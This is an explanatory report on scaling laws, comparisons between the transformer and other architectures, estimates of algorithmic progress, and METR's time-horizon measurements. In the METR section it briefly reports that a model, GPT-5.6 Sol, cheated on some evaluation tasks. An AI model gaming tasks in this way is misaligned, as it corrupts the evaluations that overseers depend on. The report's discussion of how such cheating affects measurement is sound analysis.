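Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, as Kaplan and colleagues said in 2020. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the gains shrink faster, because the formula includes a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Starting from the balanced version of GPT-3, the first tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.059, the second by 0.039 and the third by 0.026. The estimate of the floor is uncertain, and the gains would run out sooner if the floor were higher.

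The amount of text available is a second constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, hundreds of times what GPT-3 used. They also saw signs that, at the largest compute budgets, the best model size grows more slowly than their power law predicts, which would further increase the need for text.

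Predictions that gains from scaling would soon end have been unreliable, though. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than three times the compute of GPT-3, and speculated that transformers might reach their best performance around that point. They warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. The contradiction arose because their recipe gave larger models so little extra text, and Chinchilla's recipe avoids it. PaLM used nearly three times as much compute as the predicted limit and still gained abilities that smaller models lacked.

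Smaller gains in loss don't necessarily mean smaller gains in usefulness. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps 37% of the time. Halving its error rate raises that to 61%, and halving it again raises it to 78%. Whether a given drop in loss halves the error rate on real tasks has to be tested, and past attempts to predict skills from loss have done poorly.

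Reinforcement learning has not made pretraining obsolete. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.93 to −0.99. For models with 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to estimate a ceiling on the score, pretraining loss also predicted that ceiling. If the same holds for models thousands of times larger, better pretraining is still useful, partly because it makes the later training more effective.

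## Experiments comparing the transformer with other architectures

The scaling experiments of the 2020s show how much transformers improve with more compute, but not how much of the decade's progress depended on using that compute to train transformers rather than other architectures. To find out, researchers train different architectures on the same data and measure how much compute each one needs to reach the same loss.

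### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an innovation cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an LSTM needs 10¹⁷ FLOP of training to reach a loss of 5 and a transformer needs 10¹⁶, the transformer's gain is 10. In general, if the old method uses compute $C$ and the new one reaches the same performance with $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$.

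The transformer's gain over the LSTM, measured as the ratio of the compute they need to reach the same loss, can change with scale. If the LSTM needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a loss of 4 and the transformer needs 2 × 10¹⁷, the gain at that loss is 50. If the gain is lower at smaller scales, someone who ran only a small experiment would underrate the transformer for large models.

If two methods follow power laws with the same exponent, the gain from one over the other is the same at every scale, but if the exponents differ, the gain changes by a fixed factor with every tenfold increase in compute. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues found almost equal exponents for two kinds of recurrent network, but they did not test a transformer.

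### The transformer against the LSTM

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared three designs:

- an LSTM with one layer, built to a strong recipe from 2017, with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters
- a transformer close to the original design, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters
- a modern transformer of the same sizes with four later changes: rotary position encoding, a new non-linear function in the feed-forward layers, simpler normalisation placed before each part of a layer instead of after it, and a different schedule for lowering the learning rate

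The team trained every model on web text in passages of 128 tokens and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They estimated that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text and fitted a power law in compute to the loss above that floor.

| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By these exponents, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Extending the curves to the compute developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

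The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the four later refinements moved the curve without making it much steeper. Tested one at a time, the new non-linear function gave a 1.17-fold gain, rotary encoding 1.44-fold and the change in normalisation 1.87-fold. Multiplying the separate estimates for all the changes predicts a 3.55-fold gain for the modern transformer over the 2017-style one, but the fitted curves gave only 1.33-fold and a direct comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the combined gain is smaller than predicted because the parts of a network suit one another, just as a Model T engine would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. The later component changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total.

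### Where a 3,360-fold gain came from

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. They calculated that, at that scale, the best methods of 2023 needed 3,360 times less compute than an LSTM. Because the separate gains multiply, it is natural to divide up the total using logarithms, which is equivalent to counting doublings.

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
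|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's split between parameters and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing together account for 88%. "Everything else" includes mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks. The team did not test this design and took its estimate of a twofold gain from other papers. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated statistically for 2012 to 2023.

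The figure for Chinchilla is also a calculation, which compares the loss under OpenAI's recommended split with the loss under DeepMind's. It uses the constants DeepMind published in 2022, which Besiroglu and colleagues later showed to be wrong. The corrected constants give about 2.4 instead of 3.7. This hardly changes the overall result, because the transformer's share is so much larger.

If these estimates are right, better methods mostly benefited developers with a lot of compute, since the total gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is only about 20-fold. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a constant factor of 2.

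### How solid the numbers are

The advantage of 8 to 29 times was measured directly, but the 352 is an extrapolation. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest training run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure assumes more than 60,000 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger than they had measured, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing still made up most of it.

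The team's LSTMs had only one layer, while Google's 2016 translation system had eight in its encoder alone. Two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size the team tried, but these models had at most about 20 million parameters, and depth might matter more in larger ones. Following the practice of 2017, the team also traced errors back through only 32 tokens when training the LSTM, while the transformer could learn from links across all 128. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledged that more tuning might narrow the gap.

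Other features of the experiment probably favour the LSTM. Passages of 128 tokens are too short to show how badly the LSTM handles more distant text. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than time, so it leaves out the delay from computing the LSTM's states one at a time.

### Other alternatives to attention

The LSTM was the transformer's main rival in 2017, but there were others. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, using more than 100 models trained at Google with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. All the models used the same text, vocabulary, software and number of training steps. The researchers then trained each model further on language tasks such as answering questions about a passage. They fitted a line to each architecture's results against compute, where a steeper slope means that the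 architecture benefits more from scale.

| Architecture | What is different | Slope in pretraining | Slope on language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nearly the original design | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Reuses the same layer several times | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Evolved Transformer | Mixes attention with convolution | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolution | Convolution instead of self-attention | 0.32 | 0.13 |
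| MLP-Mixer | Fixed mixing of positions in the encoder | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | Cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The plain transformer benefited most from added compute overall, although other designs beat it at some sizes. On SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tasks, the smallest Evolved Transformer scored 57.1 against the plain transformer's 56.9, but the largest scored 78.3 against 81.5. A researcher who tested only small models could easily have chosen the design that did worse at the largest size.

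Pretraining loss also didn't always predict performance on downstream tasks. The largest MLP-Mixer and the second-largest transformer both reached a pretraining loss of 1.61, but the Mixer scored 58.9 on SuperGLUE and the transformer 78.3. There is evidence that models with equal loss usually have similar abilities, even when their architectures differ, but the Mixer is a clear exception. Its encoder combines positions with weights that don't depend on the content, so it has no direct way to look up the part of a passage that a question refers to.

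These results are evidence against several substitutes for attention that use less compute. They are weaker evidence about the best possible rival, because the slopes are based on at most five sizes per design and Tay and colleagues didn't test an LSTM or any other recurrent network that reads token by token.

### Convolution caught up in vision

Transformers also spread to image recognition, where a vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats each square as a token. In the early 2020s vision transformers began to replace convolutional networks, and many researchers concluded that transformers scaled better. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) challenged this conclusion with a purely convolutional network that combined mostly familiar design choices from the previous decade. The network was competitive with leading vision transformers on several benchmarks.

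Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They noted that earlier comparisons had often set new transformers against the original ResNet, a convolutional design from 2015. They instead pretrained a newer convolutional family, the NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images, then trained it further on ImageNet. The table compares their best result with published results for transformers. Compute is in thousands of core-hours on the same type of Google chip, and the team estimated the transformers' figures.

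| Network | Type | Core-hours (thousands) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

With similar compute, the convolutional networks, called NFNets, and the vision transformers did about equally well. The comparison is approximate, because the NFNets ran especially well on the chip used and the transformers had trained on a slightly smaller version of the image collection. The NFNets' loss followed a power law in compute. As compute increased, the best model size and training length grew at about the same rate as each other, much as in Chinchilla. Smith and colleagues concluded that compute and data matter most to the performance of any sensibly designed network.

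That conclusion may not carry over to language. Convolution assumes that nearby points belong together and that the same shapes appear in many places. This suits pictures, but in text the relevant word may be anywhere. Lightweight convolution fell behind the transformer in the experiments by Tay and colleagues. Transformers also let developers use similar components for text and images in a single model, a practical advantage that ImageNet scores don't measure.

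### Recurrent networks that train in parallel

The most serious challenge in language came from new recurrent networks that overcame the LSTM's slow training. State-space models, such as Mamba from 2023, update their memory by a linear rule:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the current token's vector, $h_t$ is the memory, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ control how much to keep and how much to add. Two updates in a row make another update of the same form:

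$$h_2 = A_2A_1h_0 + (A_2B_1x_1 + B_2x_2).$$

A chip can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 tokens instead of 1,000 steps. An LSTM's updates can't be combined this way because its gates apply a non-linear function to the previous state. When the trained model writes text, it updates its memory one token at a time, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

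The xLSTM is a descendant of the LSTM that, like the transformer, can be trained in parallel. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a standard transformer in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute throughout the range from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The upper end is more than 100,000 times the compute used in the LSTM experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who had to extrapolate to reach that scale.

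The reason seems to be that an xLSTM uses less compute to link tokens, so a larger model can be trained with the same total compute. Among the best models for each amount of compute, an xLSTM and a transformer of equal size had about the same loss. Most runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, where attention takes up a noticeable part of the compute, and the xLSTM's advantage grew with longer passages. The trained xLSTMs were also faster, and after a 16,000-token prompt the largest one produced each new token more quickly than the smallest transformer.

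This study measured only loss, not performance on tasks. Its transformers used full attention, without later methods that reduce the computing resources it needs. Some of the researchers work for NXAI, an Austrian company that develops the xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM.

Danieli and colleagues at Apple trained modified LSTMs with 7 billion parameters, which provide a more direct check on the LSTM baseline. They reached a perplexity of 9.16 (lower is better), compared with 9.55 for a transformer of about the same size and 8.62 for Mamba-2. If the curves of Gundlach and colleagues applied to these networks, the LSTM would have needed hundreds of times as much compute as the transformer.

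The curves probably don't apply, because the Apple team changed much more than the training method. They started from a modern transformer, replaced the attention in each layer with an LSTM, and added convolution and extra gates borrowed from Mamba. They also simplified the LSTM so the entries of its memory no longer mix directly. This suggests that much of the old LSTM's disadvantage came from the rest of the architecture, which lacked features such as residual connections and feed-forward layers, rather than from its recurrent memory.

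Recurrence has an advantage on tasks that require a model to keep track of a changing state. One such task is parity, which is determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A single layer of the modified LSTM got every answer right, while single layers of a transformer and of Mamba-2 did hardly better than guessing.

### Exact copying and recall

A network with a fixed-size memory cannot store texts of unlimited length exactly, and *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) derives how this limits copying. A memory of $b$ bits has $2^b$ possible states, and a vocabulary of $D$ tokens allows $D^L$ texts of length $L$. If there are more texts than states, some texts must leave the memory in the same state, and the network will produce the same copy for those texts. Its chance of copying a random text correctly is therefore at most $2^b/D^L$.

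A fixed memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to about 16 bits, so this memory could store roughly 2,000 random tokens. A transformer's memory grows with the text because it keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. "Repeat After Me" (2024) proved that even a two-layer transformer can copy very long random texts by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and writing the token that came next.

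Trained transformers seem to use this method. One copied well until the team inserted repeated runs of five or more tokens, which made it ambiguous where to continue. In tests with strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba. The LSTM, which was smaller because larger ones proved hard to train, never learned to copy strings of 300 letters. After training on strings of at most 50 letters, Mamba and the LSTM failed almost as soon as the strings got longer.

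The same weakness appeared in models trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, although the Mamba models generally had slightly lower perplexity than transformers of the same size. Exact recall affects few words in ordinary text, so a model can be bad at it and still have a low average loss. The xLSTM's lower loss therefore doesn't prove that it would be the better assistant for work with long documents or code.

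Recurrent models did as well as the best transformer when they received the question before the text, because they could keep only the relevant item and ignore the rest. But users often ask questions after supplying a document, when a recurrent model's fixed-size memory may no longer contain the answer. Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining a recurrent memory with some form of attention.

### Models that mix both

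Several prominent models of 2025 and 2026 combine full-attention layers with layers that use a fixed-size memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which took the details from the model's published configuration, 69 of its 93 layers use a fixed-size memory and 24 use full attention. Only the 24 full-attention layers need more memory as the text grows, so memory use grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention in every layer. In a group of seven models from 2026, the median share of full attention was also a quarter.

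The fixed-size layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, which stores associations between keys and values in a table of numbers, $S$. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report of another model with three such layers for every layer of full attention, describes the update. The layer first lets old content fade a little, giving $S'$. It then uses the new token's key $k$ to retrieve the value currently stored under that key, compares it with the token's value $v$, and adds a correction:

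$$S_{\text{new}} = S' + \beta\,k\,(v - S'^{T}k)^{T}.$$

If the table returns 7 for some key and the new value is 10, the layer writes the difference of 3, scaled by $\beta$. A simpler rule that always added the new value would leave the table with 17. Each row of the table fades at its own rate, so the layer can keep some information for a long time and drop other information quickly. Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses, applies one rate to the whole table of each attention head. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, the AliceAI team found that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

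Some developers replace full attention with attention over a limited window of recent tokens, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). This keeps memory use constant, but the model can look up exact wording only within the window. The paper also cites earlier work that found linear layers faster than ordinary attention only from about 8,000 tokens. This helps explain why linear layers became attractive when models began working through long documents and writing thousands of tokens of reasoning.

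Mixing architectures may improve a model's performance as well as reduce its cost. Moonshot trained a hybrid and a full-attention model in the same way on 1.4 trillion tokens, and *Kimi Linear* reports that the hybrid did better on both short and long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also found that hybrids learned more efficiently from pretraining than transformers did. Its explanation is that a recurrent memory can solve problems that a transformer cannot solve in one pass, which frees parameters for other tasks. Consistent with this, hybrids with Gated DeltaNet scaled better than hybrids with Mamba, which is limited to the same class of problems as the transformer, TC⁰. However, the supporting proof uses a simplified model of learning, and more stable training may also have helped.

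It is harder to tell how much the mixture contributes to a finished product. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of K3, reports that K3 was trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but that figure combines the effects of the new attention layers, new connections between layers, a sparser mixture of experts, better data and other changes to training. Moonshot also acknowledged that K3 was behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose architectures are secret.

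### A necessary breakthrough or the first of several

The decade's progress may have required the transformer. The LSTM of 2017 used compute much less efficiently, the gap grew with scale, and several other designs stopped improving when researchers made them larger. Alternatively, the transformer may have been the first of several designs that could turn large amounts of compute into better results. Convolution matched it in vision, xLSTMs reached a lower loss in language, and most layers in Kimi K3 have no full attention.

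The second reading is right about what is technically possible, since by 2025 networks without any attention could learn from trillions of tokens. But the developers of these networks drew heavily on work on the transformer. The xLSTM alternates its memory layers with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does, and the Apple team put its LSTMs into a transformer's overall structure. The developers could also use software, data and scaling methods that others had created for transformers. The experiments can't show how soon anyone would have found these designs without the transformer to build on.

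Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, making up a 77-fold disadvantage takes about three years and a 352-fold disadvantage about four. If budgets had grown just as fast without the transformer, developers who stuck with LSTMs would have been roughly three or four years behind in the scale they could afford, and further behind because of the slow sequential training. Much of the money arrived after transformers had produced impressive results, so budgets might have grown more slowly without them, which would have lengthened the delay. But researchers would have kept improving recurrent networks and might have discovered parallel training sooner, which would have shortened it. A delay of several years is therefore more plausible than no delay or one of decades.

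The evidence that attention is necessary is stronger than the evidence that the whole transformer is. Attention began as an addition to a recurrent network, and the hybrids of 2026 again combine attention with recurrence. Their developers could have saved more memory by removing full attention, but they kept it in about every fourth layer.

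## Statistical studies of the pace of progress and its sources

Comparing architectures by experiment requires training new models, which is so expensive that most experiments use small ones. Researchers can instead use the published results of existing models, including very large ones, to estimate how much models improved each year. The drawback is that developers chose their own methods, and the first to adopt new ideas were often those with the most compute.

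### Separating better methods from bigger models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. For about 230 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on a standard collection of text. They used at most three models per paper so that a series of models from one team would not count as many independent observations.

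They started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the floor because their data could not pin it down, and let both penalties shrink over time:

$$L = A\,N^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}\,y} + B\,D^{-\beta}\,e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}\,y}.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $y$ the publication date, counted in years from a fixed starting point. The constants $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ measure how fast methods improve. In this equation, a newer model performs as if it had more parameters and more text than it has. The text needed for a given loss halves every $(\beta/\beta_{\text{year}})\ln 2$ years, and the parameters needed halve every $(\alpha/\alpha_{\text{year}})\ln 2$ years. Compute is proportional to parameters times text, so the two halving rates add. If the parameters needed halved every 24 months and the text every 12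 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

The team also found a halving time of roughly eight months. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and ranked them by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. A combination of versions gave a halving time of 7.5 months, which over nine years amounts to a factor of $2^{14.4}$, or about 22,000. This is the well-known estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, although Gundlach and colleagues give the period as 2012 to 2023.

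Ho and colleagues called the 22,000 a naive extrapolation and noted that they never observed a gain of even 10,000 in their data. The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, the preprint's preferred estimate of 8.4 months gives 7,400, while the later conference version's preferred estimate of 6.1 months gives about 210,000.

A simpler check in the conference version gives slower progress. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the perplexity of two earlier ones and compared the training compute directly. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months in one case and every 16.6 months in the other. At those rates, the efficiency gain over nine years would be between 90-fold and 600-fold. These comparisons cover only a few models from 2019 to 2023, but they don't depend on the fitted equation.

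Some of the gains may also come from better data, because the equation can't separate the effect of cleaner text from that of methods that learn more from the same text. Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence that the compute needed for a given result varies by less than a factor of three across most of the web collections developers have used.

### Compute grew faster than efficiency

Training compute doubled about every six months over the same period, according to an earlier study that Ho and colleagues used. They put the total growth since 2014 at about a million-fold, but nine years of doubling every six months gives only about 260,000-fold. In 2024, Epoch AI, the research group where most of Ho's team worked, estimated almost the same growth rate for notable models, at 4.1-fold per year.

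Multiplying the million-fold gain from hardware and spending by the 22,000-fold gain from better methods gives the growth in "effective compute", about 22 billion-fold. Hardware and spending account for about 58% of the doublings in this growth, and better methods for 42%. Effective compute doubled every three to four months.

The team also divided up the improvement in perplexity from one well-known model to another among the changes that produced it. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order of making the changes.

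| From | To | More parameters | More text | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 83% | 0% | 18% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

Overall, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5% to 40% to better methods. The share due to methods fell over time, mainly because spending on compute rose quickly after 2018. They found no sign that methods improved more slowly after the transformer.

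These shares describe what developers did, not what would have happened otherwise. A developer in 2020 could have spent GPT-3's budget on an LSTM, but probably wouldn't have if LSTMs had used it inefficiently. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress their method attributes to scale may be due to the transformer.

### The transformer's share: 7, 10 or 60?

To isolate the transformer's effect, the team added to the equation a factor that lowers the loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The data included 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. The two versions of the paper give different results.

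| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Uncertainty | 3.3 to 45.7 (95% interval) | 4.3 to 34.5 (90% interval) |
| Share of all gains from better methods | 20% | 23% |

The fitted loss falls so slowly with scale that reducing it by 5% with a larger model would take seven to ten times the compute. This is equivalent to nearly two years of average progress in methods.

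Gundlach and colleagues write that the paper attributes a 60-fold gain to the transformer, but neither version of the paper gives that as its own estimate in the main text. The number probably comes from a figure of 61 that both versions quote from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which compared a transformer with a 2014 recurrent network on English-to-French translation.

The gap between these estimates and the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculated is much larger. They assumed about 10²² FLOP of training compute, and at that scale the conference version gives only an 8.4-fold gain. A likely reason is that Ho and colleagues used the same exponents for all architectures, so their equation can hardly represent an advantage that grows with scale. Transformers also became more common over time, so the estimated time trend may include some of their contribution. Ho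 and colleagues tried to estimate the trend without transformers, but the result was too noisy to use.

The experiments are better evidence on this point because they varied the architecture and held the data fixed. But the figure of 352 is an extrapolation from small models. The statistical estimate comes from real models of many sizes, although few of the large ones were recurrent.

### Whitfill's objection

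Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out a more basic problem. The equation assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. In reality, some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and text to use after seeing how well their methods work.

Suppose a company with excellent methods can release the best model with a modest amount of text, so it doesn't collect more. Its weaker competitors collect huge amounts to keep up. In the data, models trained on little text then do about as well as models trained on a lot, so the fitted $\beta$ is too low. Progress in methods depends on $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$, so the estimate of progress is too high. If the companies with the best methods also have the most text, the fitted $\beta$ is too high and the estimate of progress is too low.

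Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of text was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. Nobody knows the true correlation, but Whitfill offers one clue that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. They got a $\beta$ of about 0.04, while experiments with fixed methods found about 0.37.

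Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a possible reduction of about an order of magnitude. The factor of nine applies to the yearly rate rather than to the 22,000-fold total gain. Dividing the rate by nine would lengthen the halving time from 7.5 months to more than five years and reduce the total gain over nine years to about 3-fold.

That correction is almost certainly too large. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured an advantage of 8 to 29 times for a modern transformer over an LSTM, which already exceeds 3. The two values of $\beta$ also come from different formulas, since the one that gave 0.37 includes a floor for the loss and the one Ho and colleagues used does not. Kaplan and colleagues, who also fitted curves without a floor, got 0.095 for text. Adding a floor would raise both $\beta$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$, and Ho and colleagues report that it hardly changed their halving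 times. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says the two results could differ for many other reasons.

The general objection still applies to nearly every attempt to infer the value of methods from published models. Gundlach and colleagues add that if new methods work better at larger scale, and compute grows every year, then part of the seemingly steady progress from new ideas is due to the growth of compute.

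### How METR measures time horizons

Perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users. METR, the research group that evaluates AI agents, proposed a more practical measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR determines it in several steps:

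- It assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
- It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where nobody has a reliable time, METR uses an expert's estimate.
- It runs each model six times on every task, with software that lets the model use tools, and checks the successful runs for cheating.
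- It fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task length, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}.$$

Here $t$ is the task length, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 2 hours and $b$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

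According to emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of 50 minutes. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The table gives horizons in minutes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

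| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Older models did worse on the new tasks and recent models did better, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for the period since the start of 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for the period since the start of 2024. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the apparent speed of progress by a fifth or more.

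A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually work several times faster. A model with that horizon cannot necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone familiar with the project. Success varies widely even among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

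### Models outgrow the tasks

The intervals widened as models approached the limit of the task set. In the January version, only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. For Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, the newsletter Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours and quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

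The problem got worse in June, when METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR drops those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both numbers fit the earlier measurements. In November 2025, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon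 of 5.3 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of that length would reach 40 hours in a little over ten months.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR gave the harder tasks to better people, that could bias the doubling time too, but the data needed to check this are not public.

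Doublings of AI's time horizon may differ in difficulty even if they come at a steady pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) allowed the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI to have any smooth shape. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress in those years look faster than it was but can't explain the rapid growth since then.

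### Did progress speed up after 2024?

Other benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models have nearly solved them. SWE-bench, the collection of real software bugs, was useful for about two years, and FrontierMath went from mostly unsolved to almost solved in about nine months. A new benchmark has no earlier scores to compare with.

Capability indices try to solve this by linking many tests. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI used a formula from educational testing:

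$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

Each model has an ability $\theta$, and each question has a difficulty $b$ and a parameter $a$ for how sharply it separates strong from weak models. Two models evaluated on different tests can still be compared if other models were evaluated on both. The broader *Epoch Capabilities Index* also puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

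Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: this index, the mathematics index, METR's time horizon and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. They then added the next data point and repeated the test.

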